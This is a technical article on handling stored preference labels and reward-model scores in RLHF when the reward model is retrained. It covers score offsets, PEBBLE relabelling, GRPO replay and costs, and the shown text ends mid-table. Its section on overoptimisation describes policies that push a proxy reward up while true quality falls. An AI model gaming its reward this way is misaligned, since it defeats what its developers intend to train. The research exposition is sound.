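# Re-scoring stored preference data when the reward model changes during training

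## What is stored, and what a new reward model changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour rather than on a hand-written measure of success. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. They use RLHF where a good result is easier to recognise than to define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot or a tactful answer from a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes it as one part of post-training, the many-stage process that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The other main parts are imitation of example answers and training on tasks whose solutions a program can check.

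As an RLHF system runs, it stores the judgements people gave and the scores the reward model assigned. Developers retrain the reward model as new judgements come in. After each retraining, the stored scores come from an outdated model, and the stored judgements may be old enough that the same people would now answer differently. Researchers disagree about what to do with these scores and judgements.

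### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, whether it controls a robot or writes text. The loop in its current form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side. The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the total reward predicted by the reward model. The system showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and the person marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, so nearly all of the training signal came from the reward model.

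For language models, the loop normally runs in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents it as an algorithm that starts from a policy already trained on example answers. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 writes two responses to each prompt, and a judge labels the better one. A new reward model then trains on some combination of the k batches of labels, and the policy trains against some combination of the k reward models. The algorithm doesn't specify either combination, and much of the dispute over old records is about which ones to use.

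The policy does not maximise the score alone. Wolf and colleagues subtract a penalty, as most RLHF systems do:

$$R(x,y) = R_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, R_φ the reward model, π the policy, π_start the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written.

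### What the store holds

A stored label records a person's choice. Christiano and colleagues saved each one as a triple of two clips and a weighting, with all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each for a tie. They left out pairs that the person could not compare. The triple contains nothing from a reward model, so retraining the model does not change it. Reward models influenced which pairs people saw, but not their answers. The system trained several models at once and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

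A stored score is the number that one version of the reward model gave to one recorded response. Whether a system keeps these scores depends on its learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's latest outputs, so it can score each output with the current reward model and then discard it. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because the reward function would change during training. An off-policy algorithm also learns from the outputs of earlier policies, which are stored in a replay buffer with the scores they received at the time. All of those scores become out of date when developers replace the reward model.

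Systems also compute other quantities from the scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines the two most important. The value of a prompt is the average reward that the policy earns on it, and the advantage of a response is its own reward minus that value. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Both quantities depend on the reward model's parameters, so stored values and advantages become outdated along with the scores when the reward model changes.

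Preference pairs labelled by a model are easy to mistake for human-labelled ones because they have the same format. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys systems in which an AI model ranks candidate answers in place of a person, which is cheap but introduces biases, such as favouring the model's own answers. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for software-writing agents in which the policy compares its own attempts at a task and an algorithm turns the comparisons into rewards. Labels made by a model are its scores in another form and can become outdated in the same way. If the database does not record who or what made each judgement, nobody can later separate the model's labels from human ones.

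### Why scores from two versions do not compare

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of pairwise contests. It makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

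Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become probable. For a pair in which the person chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and large when it trails.

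Adding a constant c(x) to every score for one prompt leaves each difference unchanged, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂, so every probability and every loss also stays the same. The labels therefore do not determine c, and the overall level of a prompt's scores depends on other things, including chance variation in training. Two versions of a reward model can give the same preference probability for every pair of responses while their scores for each response differ by five points.

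People who compare scores fix the zero by convention. Statisticians make the scores sum to zero, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) does in its standard set-up. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero. They also rescaled the models they had trained, because the spread of the scores did not reflect the right degree of confidence. So both the position of zero and the meaning of a one-point gap may differ between versions.

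Centring can make selection worse when responses to many prompts share one pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the reward model's average on separately generated responses to the same prompt, and selected again. No ranking within a prompt changed, yet the selected responses were less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was at least 0.15. Evidently the per-prompt offset still held information about which prompts had good answers, even though the pairwise loss does not constrain it. Centring is safe for comparing responses to one prompt, but it is a poor general fix for a store that is also used to pick training data across prompts.

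### A worked example

Suppose the store holds three responses to one prompt, and a retrained reward model arrives.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 scores | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Version 2 scores | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Store after re-scoring C only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the fact that version 2's scores are all higher means nothing by itself. The two versions disagree about A and B. Under version 1, A leads B by 1.0 point, which gives a 0.73 probability that a person prefers A. Under version 2, A trails B by 0.8 points, and the probability falls to 0.31. Both versions rank A above C, by 1.5 points under version 1 (a probability of 0.82) and by 1.1 under version 2 (0.75).

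Re-scoring only C produces a result that neither version supports. C now has a score of 4.1 and A has 2.0, so the formula gives C a 0.89 chance of winning. Mixtures like this arise easily, for instance when the current reward model scores new responses while older entries keep their old scores.

A stale value does similar damage. If the policy produces the three responses equally often and we ignore the KL penalty, version 2's value for the prompt is 5.1 and C's advantage is −1.0, so training makes C rarer, as it should. If the system instead subtracts the value it computed under version 1, which is 1.17, C's advantage is +2.9, and training makes C more common even though both versions rank it last.

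Centring each version on its own average for the prompt would remove the error about C, since A's old score becomes 0.83 and C's new one −1.0. It would not help with B. The old centred scores still put A above B, and the current reward model ranks them the other way round. (To find version 2's average, the system would also have to run version 2 on A and B, or on some other sample of responses, at which point it has done much of the work of re-scoring.)

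### Why a judgement reverses

A reversal like the one between A and B can have three causes: the old reward model was wrong, the policy now produces responses that the old reward model was not trained on, or people's preferences have changed.

The simplest reason a new reward model reverses an old ranking is that the old model was wrong. Early versions have few labels to learn from, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Labels also contain mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. But the new model can also be wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model repeatedly with the same configuration, the runs differed in how they ordered 15 to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Some of the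 reversals after any retraining are therefore probably noise.

Changes in the policy are a separate problem, which more labels of the same kind do not solve. Ackermann and colleagues show that because a reward model has a limited number of parameters, it generally cannot match human judgement everywhere. Training therefore finds the parameter values that best fit the responses in its data, which came from an earlier policy. Different values usually fit the current policy's responses best, even with unlimited data. Their remedy retrains the reward model on the same stored labels, but weights each comparison by how much likelier its two responses are under the current policy than under the old one. This changes the scores without any new labels. By the same argument, a reward model fitted to the new policy's responses may be less accurate on the old ones, so the newest score for an old response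 is not necessarily better.

If preferences have changed, the old label was correct when the person gave it, and the old reward model may have been right to agree with it. For example, users who once liked long answers might come to want short ones. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a change because it assigns each item one fixed strength, so statisticians developed dynamic versions in which strengths vary over time. Methods for preference drift, a real change over time in what people prefer, start from the same idea. The records alone are not enough to identify the cause, because in all three cases they contain an old score, a new score and a different ranking.

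### Overoptimisation

A common reason for retraining a reward model is overoptimisation, which is training a policy so hard on a reward model that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score only approximates what people want.

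The standard measurements come from Gao and colleagues. Asking people often enough to trace the effect would have cost too much, so they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 comparisons with labels from the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on them, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A policy then trained against a proxy while the researchers tracked its gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

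$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α reflects the early gain and β (a different quantity from the penalty strength above) sets how quickly the gain turns into loss. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Past that point the policy gets worse by the gold measure even as its proxy score climbs. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a policy could train against them for longer before the decline set in.

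The same formula gives a reason to retrain. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and if α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the total becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), an improvement of βd log k over a single stage. Gao and colleagues derived this result but left testing it to others. The assumption that α and β stay constant is strong because it ignores how each new reward model uses the labels and scores from earlier rounds.

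Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, which have no separate reward model and so no stored scores to become outdated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined the effect of the number of labels in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They recommend letting K grow in step with log M. Under that rule, having ten times as many labels raises the allowed divergence by only about 2.3 units, and discarding half of the labels lowers it by about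 0.7. If this holds in practice, the number of old labels is a fairly weak reason to keep them, and a better reason would have to be based on what they cover.

Experiments that use a gold reward model can measure a proxy's errors and the effect of a changing policy, but not the effect of changing preferences, because the gold model is fixed. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they intend.

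### Four ways to handle old records

One strategy, used by the algorithm PEBBLE, is to re-score the whole replay buffer each time the reward model changes and overwrite the old scores. Another is to keep the human labels permanently and train each new reward model on the labels from all rounds. Blending combines the scores or the weights of several reward model versions into one reward, so that the policy never trains against the latest version alone. Discounting gives older labels less weight, because people may no longer want what they once chose.

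## The case for re-scoring everything with the newest reward model

A system can avoid outdated scores by never reusing them. Christiano and colleagues did this with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. They used advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the simulated robots. They made one adjustment for the changing reward, which was to tune TRPO's bonus for varied behaviour. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in a single update, so it may explore too little when the reward shifts.

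This approach is wasteful because an on-policy algorithm needs new experience for every update. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that it also wastes people's effort, because a method that uses its experience inefficiently also uses their feedback inefficiently. Their method instead keeps past experience and re-scores all of it whenever the reward model changes.

### How PEBBLE works

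PEBBLE trains simulated robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. Each transition in its replay buffer consists of a state, the action taken, the next state and a reward.

1. **Explore.** Before anyone gives feedback, the policy acts for 10,000 timesteps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer.
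2. **Query.** At regular intervals, the system picks pairs of short clips from the robot's experience, and a teacher marks the better clip in each. By default it picks the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to an even chance. The labels go into a permanent dataset.
3. **Retrain.** The reward model trains on samples from that whole dataset, old labels included.
4. **Relabel.** The new reward model scores every transition in the buffer, and its scores overwrite the stored rewards.
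5. **Learn.** The policy gathers new transitions, which the current reward model scores. SAC updates the policy on random samples from the entire buffer until the next round of queries.

The first relabelling makes the largest change. Until then, the buffer contains rewards for novelty, which are unrelated to the task. Relabelling turns those 10,000 steps of exploration into training data for walking or opening a drawer. Lee and colleagues also gave the exploration phase to an on-policy competitor. This helped on two of three walking and running tasks, but the competitor could only use the pre-trained policy as a starting point and could not learn from the exploratory transitions themselves.

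Relabelling in PEBBLE never touches the teacher's judgements. The system re-scores its experience and also keeps every label, so these two strategies are compatible.

### Why stale rewards hurt

SAC learns a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. (It is often called the critic, and it differs from the reward model, which scores only the present step.) Training minimises the squared gap between this estimate and a target:

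$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \underbrace{(r + \gamma \bar V(s'))}_{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big], \qquad \bar V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

Here r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of Q that keeps the target steady, and α sets the size of a bonus for varied behaviour.

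The target contains both a stored reward and an estimate built from other stored rewards, so errors accumulate. Suppose that every stored reward is too high by c. The target is then too high by c from the present step, by γc from the next one, by γ²c from the one after, and so on:

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the value estimate ends up too high by 100c.

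A buffer that mixes old and new rewards causes harm because its errors are uneven. A uniform error would be fairly harmless in a task with no early ending, since it would raise the value of all actions equally. Suppose one action leads to a region that the policy explored long ago, where stored rewards are 0.1 too high, and another leads to a region with current rewards. If the policy would stay in the old region indefinitely, the value function overrates the first action by nearly 10 points. If it would stay for 100 steps, the error is about 6.3 points, and for 10 steps about 1. Any of these errors could outweigh a real difference between the actions. Where old and new rewards cover similar states, the squared loss pulls the estimate towards their average, so if half of the entries are stale, the error is half as large.

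Relabelling corrects r at once, but it does not correct Q, which the system learned from the old rewards. The next target therefore combines a new reward with an old estimate of later rewards. If each pass over the buffer recomputed every value exactly, the remaining error would be multiplied by γ on each pass. At γ = 0.99, it would take 69 passes to halve and about 458 to fall to 1%. The slow copy Q̄ adds more delay. In typical settings, it moves 0.5% of the way towards Q at every second update, so the old parameters still make up half of it after about 277 updates. PEBBLE's published algorithm does not reset Q after relabelling. It relies on continued training to correct the values, which presumably works best when successive reward models differ only slightly.

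### Evidence from simulated robots

Lee and colleagues mostly used a scripted teacher, a program that prefers whichever clip earns more of the task's true reward. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained directly on the true reward. The on-policy competitor, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer algorithm, did not match that algorithm trained directly on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. This comparison is weak evidence about relabelling alone, because the two systems also differ in learning algorithm, exploration phase and choice of queries.

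In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of relabelling alone by running SAC with and without it on Quadruped-walk, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They used 1,400 labels and averaged over ten runs. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. They present the result as learning curves on this one task, so the size of the improvement on other tasks is uncertain.

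The experiment also suits re-scoring unusually well. The scripted teacher's preferences never change, and each new reward model is trained on all of its predecessor's labels plus new ones, so when two versions disagree, the newer one is more likely to be right. There would be less reason to trust the newer model if the teachers were humans whose preferences shift, or if it were trained on fewer labels.

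A second experiment comes from *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024). Their method takes transitions from a policy that acts at random (50,000 of them in the main experiments) and gives each the lowest possible reward, zero. It then trains the reward model on these guesses and puts the transitions into the replay buffer. Muslimani and Taylor added the method to PEBBLE and three related algorithms, all of which relabel the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. When they instead froze the zeros for the whole of training, performance fell on a two-legged walking task in which a simulated teacher rates single clips. They attribute the drop to error in the initial guesses, which relabelling gradually removes but freezing preserves.

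Muslimani and Taylor checked the true rewards of the random transitions and found them close to zero, so the frozen zeros were only slightly wrong. This small error in part of the buffer still did visible harm, which fits the arithmetic above. The zeros were guesses, though, not scores from an earlier reward model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that stale scores do harm.

Another of their tests shows a limit of relabelling. They replaced the random transitions with ones from a fully trained policy, again labelled them all zero, and the method failed. Relabelling did not help because the reward model itself had learned from the false zeros. Re-scoring makes the stored scores match the newest reward model, so it copies that model's mistakes to every entry, along with the chance reversals that come with any retraining.

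Relabelling the whole buffer remains in use. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a controller for the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. Instead of a human teacher, a language model read descriptions of two stretches of traffic and chose the one that better balanced goals such as traffic flow and carbon emissions. The buffer started with experience from an arbitrary stand-in reward, much as PEBBLE's starts with novelty rewards. The system collected new preferences every 5,000 steps and re-scored all stored transitions each time the reward model changed. Zhao and colleagues adopted this step from earlier work so that every reward in the buffer came from the same reward model.

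### Carrying the method to language models

Language-model training rarely has a replay buffer to relabel. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes current practice as overwhelmingly on-policy, with systems discarding responses after a few updates. It also reports that algorithms like SAC, which learn a value function from old data, remain unexplored for language models.

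Many systems instead use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no learned value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Most versions then divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

We can add a fourth response, D, to responses A, B and C from the earlier example. The current reward model scores A to D at 5.2, 6.0, 4.1 and 5.5, for an average of 5.2. If B and C kept their old scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the average would fall to 3.05.

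| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Advantage | 0.00 | +0.80 | −1.10 | +0.30 |
| Scores with B and C stale | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Advantage | +2.15 | −2.05 | −2.55 | +2.45 |

B is the best response in the group, so training should make it more common, but the mixed scores make it less common. The stale entries also distort the advantages of responses whose scores are up to date. A is an average response that should have no effect on the policy, yet it gets a large positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages but does not correct B's sign, and the mixed scores still change B's advantage from +1.15 to −0.89.

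Re-scoring all four responses fully corrects their advantages. In this respect, re-scoring suits GRPO better than SAC, because GRPO has no value function left over from the old reward model. The group average still estimates the performance of the policy that generated the responses, and the current policy might do better or worse on the same prompt.

Updating a stored advantage with a new reward model requires the whole group of responses. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) built a buffer that stores individual responses with the advantages they had when the policy generated them. They note that the system cannot refresh such an advantage without generating the group again. If the buffer kept the text of the entire group, a new reward model could at least recompute the advantage relative to the original group, but this is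 impossible if the buffer keeps only B and its old advantage.

Their buffer also leaves out any group whose members all received the same reward, because every advantage in such a group is zero. This filtering loses nothing if the scorer is fixed, but it could discard groups that would be informative under a later scorer. For instance, a judge that awards whole marks out of five may give four mediocre answers a 3 each, then score them differently after retraining.

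### Stale scores and stale policies

Old responses have a second problem, which re-scoring does not touch: an earlier policy wrote them. The current policy would produce some of them less often and others more often, so a batch of old responses misrepresents what it does now. The usual remedy is to multiply each response's contribution by an importance ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

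If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to write response B, then ρ is 0.5 and B counts for half as much. In the example above, B's contribution should be 0.5 × 0.80 = +0.40, but with the stale scores it is 0.5 × (−2.05) = −1.03. Because ρ is always positive, it can change the size of B's contribution but cannot correct its sign. Re-scoring B corrects its advantage but does not change ρ.

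Importance ratios also become less useful as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the data. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, quantify this with the effective sample size, the number of fresh responses that would be as informative as n old ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{Var}(\rho)} \le n\, e^{-\text{KL}}$$

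When the policies agree, every ratio is 1, the variance is zero, and all n responses count in full. As they diverge, a few responses get very large ratios and the rest get ratios near zero. The variance is at least e^KL − 1, where KL is the divergence between the current policy and the old one, which gives the bound on the right. At a divergence of 1, old responses count for at most 37% of their number, and at 3, at most 5%. Ma and colleagues then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to the number of updates since the policy generated the response. This assumption is rough, but it implies that the chance of replaying a response should fall exponentially with its age.

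In practice, most systems compute a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of a word), which ignores how likely the current policy is to write the tokens before it. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained policies for 1,024 updates on each batch of responses, instead of the usual four or so. With the ordinary limits on the ratio, learning levelled off early because the limits suppressed too much of the data. With looser limits, the policy improved quickly and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring responses containing a token that the current policy had become extremely unlikely to write. Later tokens in those responses could still have ordinary ratios, so training kept adjusting the policy for situations it would almost never reach. Removing those responses stabilised training. The resulting method matched or beat standard GRPO on four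 of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) separate the two problems most clearly in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved every response and reward from a training run, went back to the same starting model, and applied the same updates to the saved data in the original order. A program had marked each answer right or wrong, so the stored rewards could not go out of date, but the replay still failed. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. With importance ratios, the replay followed the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

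They attribute the instability to the average reward that such algorithms subtract. The subtraction does not change the average update when a policy learns from its own output, but when it learns from another policy's output, the subtraction pushes it away from the policy that wrote the responses. A tiny difference between the two policies, perhaps from numerical rounding, therefore grows with each update. A system that re-scored its buffer perfectly but still subtracted the average reward would have the same problem, so correct scores are not enough to make old responses safe to use.

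Sheng and colleagues found that imitation worked much better. They trained the starting model to reproduce the saved responses, both right and wrong, without using the rewards. With one update per batch in the original order, the model's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's, on average across four benchmarks. Stale scores cannot affect this procedure, but it recovers the policy that the old scorer produced, so it cannot move that policy towards a new reward model.

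### What recent replay studies test

Despite these difficulties, several recent studies report that language models benefit from replay. Yoo and colleagues add old responses to each batch of new ones and delete any response after ten training steps. They favour responses with large advantages, such as the one correct answer in a group of failures. Ma and colleagues favour responses with large rewards, positive or negative, but favour them less as they age. *ExGRPO* selects past responses by their correctness and the policy's uncertainty about them. Each study compares its method with on-policy training.

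| | Source of the rewards | On-policy training → replay |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Automatic check of the answer, +1 or −1 | Average on five mathematics benchmarks: 11.18 → 11.79% (0.6 billion parameters), 15.86 → 16.46% (1.7 billion), 27.77 → 29.43% (4 billion) |
| Ma and colleagues | Matching answers, game scores | Question answering with a search engine: 0.508 → 0.742; competition mathematics: 0.205 → 0.242; a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3: 0.493 → 2.304 |
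| *ExGRPO* | Automatically checkable answers | Average gain of 3.5 points on mathematical and 7.6 on general benchmarks |

The gains depend on how a system handles old responses. When Ma and colleagues removed the age-based reduction, scores fell to 0.336 on the search task and −0.907 on the puzzle, well below on-policy training. Yoo and colleagues' largest model dropped to 26.94% when each batch came from a single pool of new and old responses, with no minimum share of new ones. Their best result at that size is also uncertain, because the gain was 1.66 points and the standard deviation across runs was 2.25.

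*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats buffer design as a trade-off. Old responses add noise, reusing the same ones reduces variety, and generating new ones takes computation. The paper concludes that strict on-policy training is the wrong choice when generation takes a lot of computation, and that a well-designed buffer can greatly reduce that computation without making the final model worse. According to Yoo and colleagues, the paper's buffer draws responses either uniformly or in favour of correct ones, which suggests that its rewards also come from checking answers.

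None of the three studies in the table tests re-scoring. Their scorers are fixed, so re-scoring a stored response would give the same reward. The studies do support a premise of the case for re-scoring, that old responses are worth keeping. They also suggest how long to keep them. Yoo and colleagues got their best results with a limit of ten steps, and Ma and colleagues' rule halves a response's priority about every 350 updates by default. If a developer retrains the reward model less often than responses expire, few stale scores accumulate.

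An experiment to test re-scoring would retrain the reward model at intervals, replay old responses with importance ratios in every condition, and compare training on the original scores with training on updated ones. PEBBLE's experiment on Quadruped-walk has roughly this form. Until someone runs an equivalent experiment on language models, the argument for re-scoring their training data rests on the arithmetic and on results from robots.

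### Judges that change during training

Some language-model systems change their judge while the policy trains. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks, comparing its responses against written criteria. Its developers keep updating the critic during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that a program can check. DR Tulu (2025), a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, changes the criteria instead. During training, a language model examines the policy's latest answers to a question and writes new criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones. The system keeps the criteria that separate the answers most clearly.

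Both systems score new responses to a prompt as a group, so the same version of the judge produces every score in the average. They avoid the problem much as Christiano and colleagues did, by learning from new responses instead of old ones.

If developers added a replay buffer to such systems, the amount of re-scoring would depend on what had changed. Updating a critic like Kimi K2's makes every stored score out of date. Changing a rubric requires less re-scoring, provided that the model applying it stays the same and the buffer stores a separate mark for each item. For example, if a question has 50 stored answers and ten rubric items, replacing one item requires 50 new marks rather than 500. Answers to questions whose rubrics have not changed need no new marks.

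### The cost of re-scoring

For robots, the computation required is a weak objection to re-scoring everything, even though the total work for a growing buffer increases with the square of the number of retrainings. If a robot adds 5,000 transitions between retrainings, as in Zhao and colleagues' system, the first relabelling covers 5,000 transitions, the second 10,000, and the hundredth 500,000. That adds up to about 25 million scoring calls, roughly 50 times as many as scoring each transition once. But their reward model is an ensemble of three small networks with 256 units per layer, which can process transitions in very large batches.

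Reward models for language are often thousands of times larger or more, so the number of responses re-scored matters. Suppose the policy answers 128 prompts eight times each per training step, producing 1,024 new responses, and each step also replays 512 old ones drawn at random. A small buffer holds responses from the last ten steps, as in Yoo and colleagues' method. A large one holds 50,000 responses, the capacity that Ma and colleagues use. In both, new responses replace the oldest.

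| Scoring calls per retraining | Retraining every 100 steps | Retraining every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring new responses | 102,400 | 10,240 |
| Re-scoring the small buffer | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Re-scoring the large buffer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Re-scoring only what training draws, small buffer | at most 2,816 | at most 2,816 |
| Re-scoring only what training draws, large buffer | about 12,800 | about 4,600 |

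Re-scoring everything adds 10% to the amount of scoring when the buffer is small and retraining is infrequent, but multiplies it almost sixfold when the buffer is large and retraining is frequent. Re-scoring each response only when it is drawn for training avoids most of the extra scoring, because many responses leave the buffer before they are used again. The system needs to record which version of the reward model produced each score and refresh the score when that version is out of date. Keeping the old score beside the new one takes almost no space and preserves the evidence of where the two versions disagree.

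Re-scoring responses only when training draws them takes fewer calls, but it has two complications. Under GRPO, refreshing one response means re-scoring its whole group, since the group average may have changed. If training draws responses singly, each draw may need eight calls, and for the small buffer the total could approach the 10,240 calls of re-scoring everything. Drawing whole groups avoids this. The second complication arises in systems that choose responses by their scores, where a stale score also affects which responses training draws. Under Ma and colleagues' settings, a response with a stored reward of 6 comes up about 2.9 times as often as one of the same age with a reward of 1. If the current reward model would give both a 1, the system still draws the first more often until a draw refreshes its score. A response whose old score was too low may wait a long time to be re-scored,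 or leave the buffer before that happens.

Whether re-scoring is worthwhile depends on how much time and compute it would take to write new responses instead. An ordinary reward model reads a finished response in one pass, whereas the policy needs a pass for every token it writes. The gap widens when responses involve outside tools. Ma and colleagues describe training a search agent on 128 prompts at a time, with eight attempts per prompt and up to five searches per attempt, which can add up to over 5,000 searches per round. Generation often takes more than 70% of the total time in such training. Re-scoring an old attempt requires no searches. For a chatbot that answers in a single turn, new responses take much less time and compute, and a developer may do better to discard the old ones. Re-scoring can also lose its advantage if the judge is itself a large model that writes out its reasoning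 before scoring, since one judgement can then take as much compute as a new response.

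## The case for keeping human labels and retraining on all of them

Re-scoring copies the newest reward model's mistakes into the stored data, and the number of mistakes depends largely on the labels that model was trained on. PEBBLE keeps every label, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 for the Atari games so that new labels would carry enough weight.

The case for keeping every human label is that labels are evidence of what people chose, while scores are estimates calculated from thousands of those choices. A better estimate can replace an old score without changing what anyone chose. On this view, a developer should keep every label, discard the old reward model and its scores, and train a new model on all the labels.

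Suppose four people compare the same two responses and three choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in scores that best fits their choices is log 3, or 1.10. Six more people then compare the pair and split evenly, which alone implies a gap of zero. Refitting on all ten choices, six of them for A, gives log(6/4), or 0.41. Averaging the two stored gaps would give 0.55, because the stored scores don't include the number of labels behind each gap. Training on only the newest six labels would give zero and ignore the first four.

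The calculation assumes that all ten people answered the same question in the same way. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) builds this assumption into its theory. In each round, the algorithm updates the policy using all the data collected so far, generates new pairs of responses, and queries an oracle P* for the winner of each pair. P* does not depend on the round, so a label from round 1 is as good a sample of it as a label from round 20. If preferences changed between rounds, pooling the labels would average the old preferences with the new ones.

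### Anthropic's weekly updates

Language-model researchers adopted repeated retraining early. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one version of the algorithm keeps collecting labels during policy training and periodically retrains the reward model. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with an agent that builds towers on request. For the second round, the researchers trained the reward model on the data from both rounds.

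The fullest early account comes from Anthropic, in work by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They produced three batches of helpfulness comparisons:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
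|---|---|---|
| A model without preference training | 44,000 | 74% |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 70% |
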